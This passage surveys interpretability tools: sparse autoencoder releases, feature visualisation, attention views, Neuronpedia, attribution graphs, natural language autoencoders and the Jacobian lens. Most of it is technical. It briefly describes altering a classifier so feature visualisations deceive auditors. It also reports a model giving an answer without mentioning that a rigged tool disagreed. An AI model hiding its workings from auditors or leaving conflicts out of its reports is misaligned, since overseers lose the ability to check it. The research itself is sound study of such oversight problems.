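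Despite the volume of data, Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once. They trained several dictionaries with different sparsity levels on the same data and wanted to be able to retrain any of them. Saving the activations has no benefit for someone who needs only one dictionary.

Stored activations also have to reach the training hardware quickly. With eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,072 features. Training at that speed requires about 91,000 activations, or 1.3 GB, per second, and a pass over 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The team built data servers that let several training jobs share each disk read.

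### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in August 2024, when most published SAEs for modern models covered a single layer. Its main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. There are more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity are counted. The team used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

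Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, for the newer Gemma 3 models:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Places in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same |
| Features, at every layer | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 16K and 262K |
| Features, at selected layers | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
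| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Cross-layer transcoders | None | For the 270M and 1B models |
| Chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | A chat version of every dictionary |
| Activations stored | About 22 PB | About 110 PB |

The first release also covers three layers of Gemma 2 27B. The 110 PB figure comes from Endigest's automatic summary of Google DeepMind's announcement, which also gives a total of over 1 trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues do not publish a figure for the total computation.

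They don't give a total number of dictionaries either, but their list of settings allows an estimate. The five models have 188 layers in total. Three places per layer, two widths and two levels of sparsity make 12 SAEs for each layer, or 2,256 in all, and the chat versions double that to 4,512. This count excludes the transcoders and the extra settings at selected layers.

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which adds up the reconstruction errors of nested parts of the dictionary, for example the first 4,096 features, the first 8,192 and all 16,384. General features then tend to come first and specialised ones later. According to SAELens, this helps reduce absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific feature activates instead.

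The release also includes crosscoders, which learn one set of features for four layers of a model. To save time, McDougall and colleagues initialized the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders from SAEs and transcoders already trained on single layers. In their attribution graphs for a prompt on Gemma 3 1B, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the output, and skip connections reduced the number further.

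### Dictionaries for Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen

Llama Scope covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four kinds of dictionary and two widths (32,000 and 128,000 features). Sixty-four of them are transcoders. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), published a year later, reports that its authors knew of no public transcoders for this model. They loaded their SAEs through a version of SAELens that could not yet load Gemma Scope's transcoders, and dictionaries outside the usual loading library are easy to overlook.

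Fewer SAEs are available for larger Llama models. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, lists an SAE by Goodfire that covers only the layer 50 residual stream of the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. The update also adds BatchTopK SAEs by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and lists SAEs by Arditi and Chen for seven layers each of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

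Qwen-Scope is the largest of the 2026 releases described here. Its 544 SAEs, with up to 128,000 features each, cover the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen team used them to fix faults in its own models. In one case, a model included Chinese text in its answer to an English prompt. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English.

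Two of the seven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. For these two, the team released a dictionary of 32,000 features with 50 active per token and one of 128,000 with 100 active. Because the dictionaries differ in both settings, someone comparing them can't tell which setting caused a difference. Comparing model sizes is also awkward, because the team trained the Qwen3.5-27B dictionaries on the chat version and all the others on base models.

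OpenMOSS's Llama Scope 2 is for Qwen3-1.7B, despite its name. It accompanies a method OpenMOSS introduced in February 2026 that uses transcoders for the MLPs and a second kind of dictionary, Lorsa, for attention. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs using transcoders and Lorsa together. They also added support in circuit-tracer for a set of TopK transcoders from Meta.

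Reuse also depends on licences. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists Gemma Scope 2 under a Creative Commons licence, Llama Scope's transcoders under Apache 2.0, and a set for four Qwen3 models under MIT. The paper also uses cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with their creator's permission. The language models have separate terms.

### How the choices affect results

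Researchers can't change the width of a dictionary they download, meaning the number of features it has. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same L0. They also note that one feature in a narrow dictionary often splits into several specialised ones in a wider dictionary, so a count of "features about chemistry", for example, depends on the width. To help people study this, they released a series of dictionaries for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from 16,000 to 524,000 and matching penalty strengths.

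Dictionaries from the same release can differ widely in sparsity. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the model cards for Gemma Scope 2 give an L0 of about 10–20 for "small" dictionaries, 30–60 for "medium" and 60–150 for "big". The same token may therefore have 15 active features in one dictionary and 120 in another. For the first Gemma Scope, many users load the "canonical" SAEs, which have an L0 near 100. Its transcoders had no such default, so *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses one picked by hand for each layer. The L0 of the chosen transcoders ranges from 70 to 115 across the first eleven layers, so differences between those layers may partly reflect differences in sparsity.

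The training method matters more for some purposes than for others. In a test on Gemma 2 9B that Lieberum and colleagues reproduce, human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. But *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAEs trained with Anthropic's version of JumpReLU seemed to do better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. Sparse probing predicts a property of a text from a few features, and this comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

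A dictionary also works best on text like its training data. Lieberum and colleagues tested theirs on several kinds of text and found the smallest increase in loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect Europarl had the largest increase because the training text was mostly English. A researcher who finds few clear features for Finnish may therefore be using a dictionary that misses features the model has.

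Dictionaries trained on a base model often work on its chat version. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted base-model SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs compared less well on reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that chat training adds some new features that the base-model SAEs would miss but that have little effect on predicting the next word. Someone studying refusals might need those features. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues continued training each base dictionary on responses that the chat model had generated.

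Some findings hold across different sparse dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether feature labels still fit when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. Its main analysis on Gemma 3 27B gave similar results with different dictionary widths and L0 values. The overall pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

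Even with every setting fixed, the random starting values of the weights affect which features an SAE learns. A 2025 study cited in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states this result in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, four evenly spaced directions fit them equally well at any rotation, so only the starting values determine which four the SAE learns.

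Most releases offer one dictionary per setting, so their users can't check for this. Gemma Scope 2 is a partial exception. At four layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues released versions with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0, though their paper doesn't compare these versions. If a feature appears under only one seed, it is weak evidence for a distinct concept in the model. A feature's absence from a dictionary is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since wider dictionaries capture some features that narrower ones miss entirely.

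## Visual interfaces for network internals

Someone who downloads a dictionary of 16,000 features still has to work out what each one responds to. Researchers usually start with visualizations. For image networks, they compute an image that activates one unit, meaning a neuron or a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position in the image). For language models, they display attention weights or collect the text passages that most activate a neuron or feature.

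### Images that excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction increases the unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly used whole channels as targets. If $a_{ij}(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $(i, j)$ for an image $x$, the program looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(x) - \lambda R(x)\Big]$$

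where $R$ penalises unnatural images.

Without such a constraint, called regularisation, the search produces fine-grained noise that excites the channel strongly but never occurs in photographs. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third option is to restrict the search to images from a generator trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the generator.

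A single image may also show only part of what a unit responds to. For one channel, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

Lucid is an open-source library for visualizing neural networks in Google's TensorFlow. In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website built with Lucid that shows images for every neuron in eight vision models. OpenAI estimated that computing such a collection can take hundreds of GPU hours, while a visitor can look up a neuron in seconds. Each neuron has its own link, so anyone can check a specific claim, such as that one neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. According to InfoQ (2020),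 the pages also showed the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly.

Activation atlases, which researchers at Google and OpenAI introduced in 2019, visualize combinations of neurons. To make one, a program collects activations from about a million images and arranges them on a plane so that similar ones are close together. It then averages the activations in each square of a grid and computes an image for each average.

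Feature visualisations can completely misrepresent what a unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered the image classifier Inception-V1 by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The altered unit responds to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthetic images, so its visualisation shows a doughnut. They altered every unit in the last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could therefore hide what a model does from an auditor who relies on feature visualisation.

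Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs of a class produced in an unaltered Inception-V1 with those produced by the visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were no more similar to those for the cat visualisation than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested only the last-layer units of one network, but these should be the easiest units to visualise, since each one stands for a known class.

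The inputs that excite a unit most and least do not determine how it responds to other inputs. The functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, but at 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's response from these two extreme inputs is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's range.

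The best-known examples may also look clearer than most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 follow-up to the feature visualisation work, uses the same classifier (there called GoogLeNet) because its neurons seem unusually meaningful.

### Colours that represent attention weights

An attention display shows numbers the model has already computed. The invented weights below belong to an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Each row is a token that attends (the query), and each column is a token it attends to (the key).

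| Query | Start marker | "red" | "fox" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.00 | | | |
| "red" | 0.95 | 0.05 | | |
| "fox" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| "red" | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A heat map colours each cell by its weight. The 0.80 in the last row means the second "red" takes 80% of its weighted average from "fox". The high values in the first column mean little, because heads attend there by default.

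*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which draws a line from each query to its keys. Colours distinguish the heads, and heavier lines mean larger attention weights. The model view shows every head in every layer at once. A third view shows how individual numbers in the query and key vectors produce an attention weight, but it works only with modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

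CircuitsVis, by Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, is a set of display functions for Python notebooks and web pages. The example in TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* colours a list of tokens by any list of numbers, which could come from a TransformerLens cache:

```python
from circuitsvis.tokens import colored_tokens

colored_tokens(["red", "fox", "red"], [0.05, 0.06, 0.80])
```

These numbers are the largest weight in each token's row, excluding the start marker. Anthropic's HeadVis tool colours text the same way, so the second "red" would stand out here. Users can switch to the largest weight in each column, which gives 0.06, 0.80 and 0.05, and "fox" would stand out instead. Anthropic's *headvis* explains that the display skips the first row and column when finding these maxima. Otherwise the first "red" would be brightest, although the head is doing nothing useful there.

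In May, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) announced *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads. BertViz shows a head's behaviour on text the user supplies, whereas HeadVis also collects examples from a large dataset. In June, Lin and Chanin added HeadVis to Neuronpedia, with pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026). Visitors can rank a model's heads by measures such as the induction score, the average attention weight at the positions where an induction head should attend. Lin and Chanin used this score to find an induction head among the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

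### Whether attention weights explain outputs

The colours show a head's attention weights, but the head's effect also depends on the value vectors it averages with those weights. A weight of 0.80 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.12 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.6.

BertViz's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions, and links to the main papers in the debate. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights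 separately for each input, without training a model to produce them. When they trained such models, the substitute weights guided a simpler network less well than the originals did. So the weights carry information about the task, but a large weight is not enough to show that a word caused the output. Both studies predate most work on large language models, which have many more heads and layers.

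In a large transformer, the token highlighted in an attention display may not reveal what the head is responding to. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, because the head was responding to a mismatch between countries.

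HeadVis can uncover some of this by using a sparse dictionary. If the query position has features with values $f_a$ and directions $d_a$, and the key position has features with values $g_b$ and directions $e_b$, then the attention score before the softmax is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,(d_a W_Q)\cdot(e_b W_K)$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes.

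### Pages of top-activating text

To make a page for a neuron or feature in a language model, a program runs the model on a large amount of text, records the activation at every token, and keeps the passages with the highest values. The page shows these passages with each token coloured by its activation. For a feature, the page often also lists the words whose logits the feature's direction raises most.

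*SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) provides a library called sae_vis for creating such pages. Users can start from a feature and see the passages that activate it most, or enter a prompt and see which features score highest on it. According to SourcePulse's *sae_vis*, the layout follows the one in Anthropic's published research. Neuronpedia generates the data for its feature pages with a related tool, SAEDashboard.

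OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in March 2024, lets users run experiments on a model without writing code. A user can ask why GPT-2 produced one token rather than another, and the tool lists the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features that contributed, each with an automatically generated label. The user can then change a component's activation and see how the output changes.

Top passages are a very small sample of a feature's activations. If a feature is active on 1% of the tokens in a text of 10 million tokens, a page with its top 20 passages shows 20 peak activations out of 100,000, all from the extreme high end of the range.

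The choice of text also affects what a neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used several datasets to find the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. For neuron 221, for example, the top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another suggested a different one. A researcher with only one dataset would have given the neuron a plausible but wrong label. Linear combinations of neurons showed the same problem, so replacing neurons with learned directions doesn't by itself solve it.

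Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to datasets that cover only narrow slices of English. As a simplified example of the second cause, suppose a direction's score is the sum of two coordinates, one for sport and one for dialogue. In news articles only the sport coordinate varies, so a match report at $(5, 0)$ has the top score of 5. In novels only the dialogue coordinate varies, and a conversation at $(0, 5)$ has the same score. A researcher who looked at the top examples from only one dataset would see a clear pattern but miss part of the direction's meaning.

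HeadVis shows a similar effect for attention heads. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues looked at the head's top examples from a general dataset and found no multiple-choice questions among them. Their best guess is that the head finds whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat.

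### How to check an interpretation

The simplest improvement is to sample from the whole range of activations. HeadVis's data format divides the examples for each head into ten groups by activation strength, so users can check whether their explanation fits the weaker ones. In April 2026, Neuronpedia described a stricter test for researchers studying single weights in a language model whose weights are mostly zero. The researchers look at examples from different bands of effect size, and consider a weight understood when they can write a short program that predicts when it matters.

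Using several datasets guards against the BERT illusion, provided that they really differ. Researchers can also write their own test inputs. Luger and colleagues suspected that one head attends to the item that doesn't belong in a list. They generated 185 sentences, each listing four cities in a country and one foreign city, and the country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of them. Another head joins the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year, they found that it attends strongly only up to 1986.

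Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations only to suggest hypotheses, and always alongside real examples. To confirm a hypothesis, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching.

Causal checks can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't use the information in that direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation carries information that no later layer uses, while the second affects the output but is always zero. The base activation is $(0, 0)$ and the source activation is $(2, 0)$. Swapping the component along $r = (0.71, 0.71)$, by the formula given earlier for pyvene, produces about $(1, 1)$, and the nonzero second coordinate changes the output. Patching the whole activation is a useful comparison,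 because it would give $(2, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged.

### Which tools people still maintain

Lucid is the clearest case of an abandoned tool. Ecosyste.ms lists it as archived, with its last update in February 2023, and its code never supported TensorFlow 2. Other developers have adapted it for PyTorch. Extending Microscope's collection to a new model would require either the old code or a PyTorch adaptation.

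OpenAI has not archived Transformer Debugger, but its last update was in June 2024, and SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger* rated it inactive in early 2026. Part of its code is still in use. Neuronpedia offers Transformer Debugger's method for labelling attention heads, which produces descriptions such as "attends to the word 'capital' from the start of the sequence".

When Ecosyste.ms checked BertViz in April 2025, its code had not been updated since August 2023. By June 2026, the README in Gitpedia's *Bertviz* had small changes, including new instructions for starting a notebook, so the project still gets some attention. CircuitsVis is in the TransformerLens project's GitHub account.

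Anthropic released the code for HeadVis as a reference implementation and says it will not maintain it or accept contributions. The scripts that run the model are unfinished, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to complete them. Neuronpedia hosts a version that received updates in July 2026, according to its *The Residual Stream*. The hosted version is the easier choice for anyone whose model it supports.

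## Neuronpedia and the hosting of features and circuits

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the free website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of the smallest GPT-2 model. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote labels for neurons, and a language model scored the labels. The game collected more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

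Lin came to think the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 he closed it and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, turned the site into a tool for researchers, many of whom were then training SAEs. An API followed in March 2024. A year later, Lin released the code and more than 4 TB of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million features and other directions, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations. Until then, every new collaboration had to wait for Neuronpedia's engineers. Lin hoped researchers would now write some of the code themselves.

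### From activations to a web page

Feature 46012 in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for layer 53 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B is a typical Neuronpedia entry. According to its page, the examples come from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, taken from two collections of chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 262,144 features, so a full record of every feature's value on every token would contain 32 trillion values, nearly all of them zero. The site therefore stores only a small selection for each feature.

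A language model then writes the label. In the method used here, documented in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the model receives 24 tokens around each peak activation and the words whose logits the feature raises most. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the label "for and let loops with j", meaning program loops that use a variable called j.

Each feature has a page whose web address identifies the model, the dictionary and the feature number. Visitors can enter text there to see whether the feature responds, or use the feature to steer the model. They can also search more than 50 million features by comparing the meaning of a query with the features' labels, though this misses features with wrong labels. A second search runs a text through the model and ranks the features by how strongly they activate, so it doesn't depend on labels. All these functions are available through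 the API.

### How labels are scored and where they go wrong

The page for feature 46012 displays "No Scores", so nobody has tested its label there. In the scoring method OpenAI published in 2023, a language model reads the label and a new passage, then predicts the feature's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For example, if the model predicts 0, 2, 8 and 2 for four tokens whose real activations are 0, 0, 6 and 2, the score is 0.95.

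Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which presents an open labelling pipeline from EleutherAI, introduces five other scoring methods. In one of them, detection, the language model only decides which passages activate the feature. The score depends on which inactive passages are included. For feature 46012, the label "computer code" could get a perfect score if the inactive passages are ordinary chat messages, but it would fail if they are loops with a variable called i.

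A high score also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that dictionaries for models with random weights can score about as well as those for trained models.

Many labels are bad because of what the labelling model is shown. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates just before the digit 8. Using the site's older method, which concentrated on the tokens where the activation peaks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the feature "citation numbers". A newer method, which also lists the tokens that come next, produced "say 8". Another feature's old label mixed locations, political words and code, but the tokens whose logits it raised were all cities. Lin warns that the new method may miss patterns spread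 over longer passages because it works largely from lists of tokens.

Other labels are too vague to use easily. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled a Llama Scope feature as design-related content "in the context of comics or furniture". A reader can't tell from this label whether the feature responds to unrelated things or the labelling model found no pattern. Two labels for the same feature can also differ in scope. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B has a Neuronpedia label that is just "lens" and another that also covers words such as "aperture". Typing "aperture" into the page's test box would show which label is more accurate.

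### Computing an attribution graph

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that graphs which features caused a particular output, which a feature page doesn't show. The library analyzes a single prompt at a time, using a method Anthropic had developed for its Claude models. Neuronpedia runs the library for visitors, who had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025.

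The main obstacle is that an MLP is non-linear, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on everything else in the stream. circuit-tracer therefore replaces every MLP with a transcoder, whose output is a sum of features. It also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had on this prompt. Each feature's input, before its activation function, is then a linear sum of contributions from earlier nodes. In the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

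$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\big(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\big)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ the direction it writes, $e_t$ the direction the target reads, and $J$ the frozen linear map between them.

For example, ignoring the rescaling, a source with activation 4 might write along $(1, 0)$ and a target might read along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If both are at the same token, the stream carries the vector unchanged and the edge weight is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$. If the source is at an earlier token, its output has to pass through an attention head. If the head gives that token a weight of 0.5 and turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, the edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. One backward pass from the target gives the weights of all its incoming edges.

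Before circuit-tracer, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits path by path, keeping only the strongest paths at each step. circuit-tracer computes the whole table of edges, which takes a lot of memory because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses circuit-tracer, limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

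### Error nodes and pruning

Transcoders don't reproduce MLP outputs exactly, so circuit-tracer adds the difference as an error node. If an MLP outputs $(2, 1)$ and the transcoder predicts $(1.7, 1.2)$, the error node is $(0.3, -0.2)$. With these corrections, the altered model gives exactly the original output on the prompt being analyzed. Goodfire calls this a local replacement model, as opposed to a full replacement model, which leaves the errors uncorrected. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it ends without an explanation.

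The raw graph is too dense to read, so the library prunes it by influence. It takes the absolute size of each edge and divides it by the total entering the same node. If the output receives 3 from feature F and 1 from feature G, their shares are 75% and 25%. If F in turn receives half its input from a token and half from an error node, each of those has an influence of 37.5% through F. With these shares in a matrix $P$, the influence along paths of every length is

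$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$$

In their example, Hanna and colleagues keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence and enough edges to account for 95%. The share of influence that begins at tokens instead of error nodes is a useful check on the graph. Here it is 62.5% if all of G's input comes from tokens. Hanna and colleagues warn that the graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

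### Reading the graph for "The keys on the cabinet"

One published graph traces how Gemma 2 2B predicts the next word after "The keys on the cabinet". The correct continuation is a plural verb such as "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A reader starts at the output node and clicks through its strongest inputs, whose feature pages open beside the graph. One feature appears to activate at the end of plural subjects. Features with similar roles can be grouped into a "supernode", which Hanna and colleagues did by hand to reduce the graph to a readable diagram.

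The subject ends at "cabinet", but "keys", three tokens earlier, makes it plural. An attention head must have moved that information. An edge can show that a feature at "keys" contributed to one at "cabinet", but because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can't show why the head attended to "keys". Hanna and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

The graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model, so the library lets users change features and rerun the prompt. This example from the paper sets one feature to 5:

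```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
    model_name="google/gemma-2-2b", transcoder_set="gemma")

new_logits, new_activations = model.feature_intervention(
    "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of",
    [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)])   # layer, position, feature, new value
```

For the keys graph, a reader would set the plural-subject feature to zero and check whether "are" becomes less likely relative to "is". Grouping features into supernodes takes more work than running this test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that automatically suggests and labels supernodes that Neuronpedia can display.

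The Lorsa graphs that Neuronpedia added in April 2026 also represent attention. Lorsa replaces each attention block with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active head appears as a triangle in the graph. According to Lin and colleagues, selecting a triangle also lists the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to the head attending from one position to another. For the keys prompt, the list might pair a feature at "cabinet" that marks the end of a subject with a feature at "keys" for plural nouns. So far this works for only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, because each new model needs a full set of both kinds of dictionary.

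### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

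$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The two models first learn from summaries written by Claude, since without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished NLAs in the paper account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

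In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because an "ends in 91" feature from the original question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

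The training doesn't reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often makes up details. On a passage about Korean history, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims were more reliable when they were repeated at several tokens. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which people can verify, not claims about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The method takes a lot of compute: the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of output.

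In May 2026, Neuronpedia began hosting natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the default API limit as 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. Lin and Chanin also passed SAE features to the NLA verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels. Labeling features this way could be cheaper than using a frontier model, but they don't know why it works.

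### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, added in July, is a relative of the logit lens and lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

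$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Neuronpedia demonstrates the Jacobian lens by asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spiders" ranks first in the lens's readout of the model's activations, although it isn't in the question. The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

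In tests with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered it more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

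The standard lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a model may carry out well-practised behaviour without using the representations the lens reads, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. By 10 July, in the week of the launch, Neuronpedia provided ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Users can also replace one word's direction with another's while a model runs, but in small models it is easy to make the change too strong.

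### Neuron pages and ICA Lens

In November 2026, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them in nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, according to its blog. At least about 85% of the neurons therefore have no community explanation. Neuron pages need no trained dictionary, so they avoid the errors that dictionaries introduce. But a single neuron often responds to several concepts, and its activation is rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when it is active. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to work from a broad explanation of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly towards the neuron's separate meanings.

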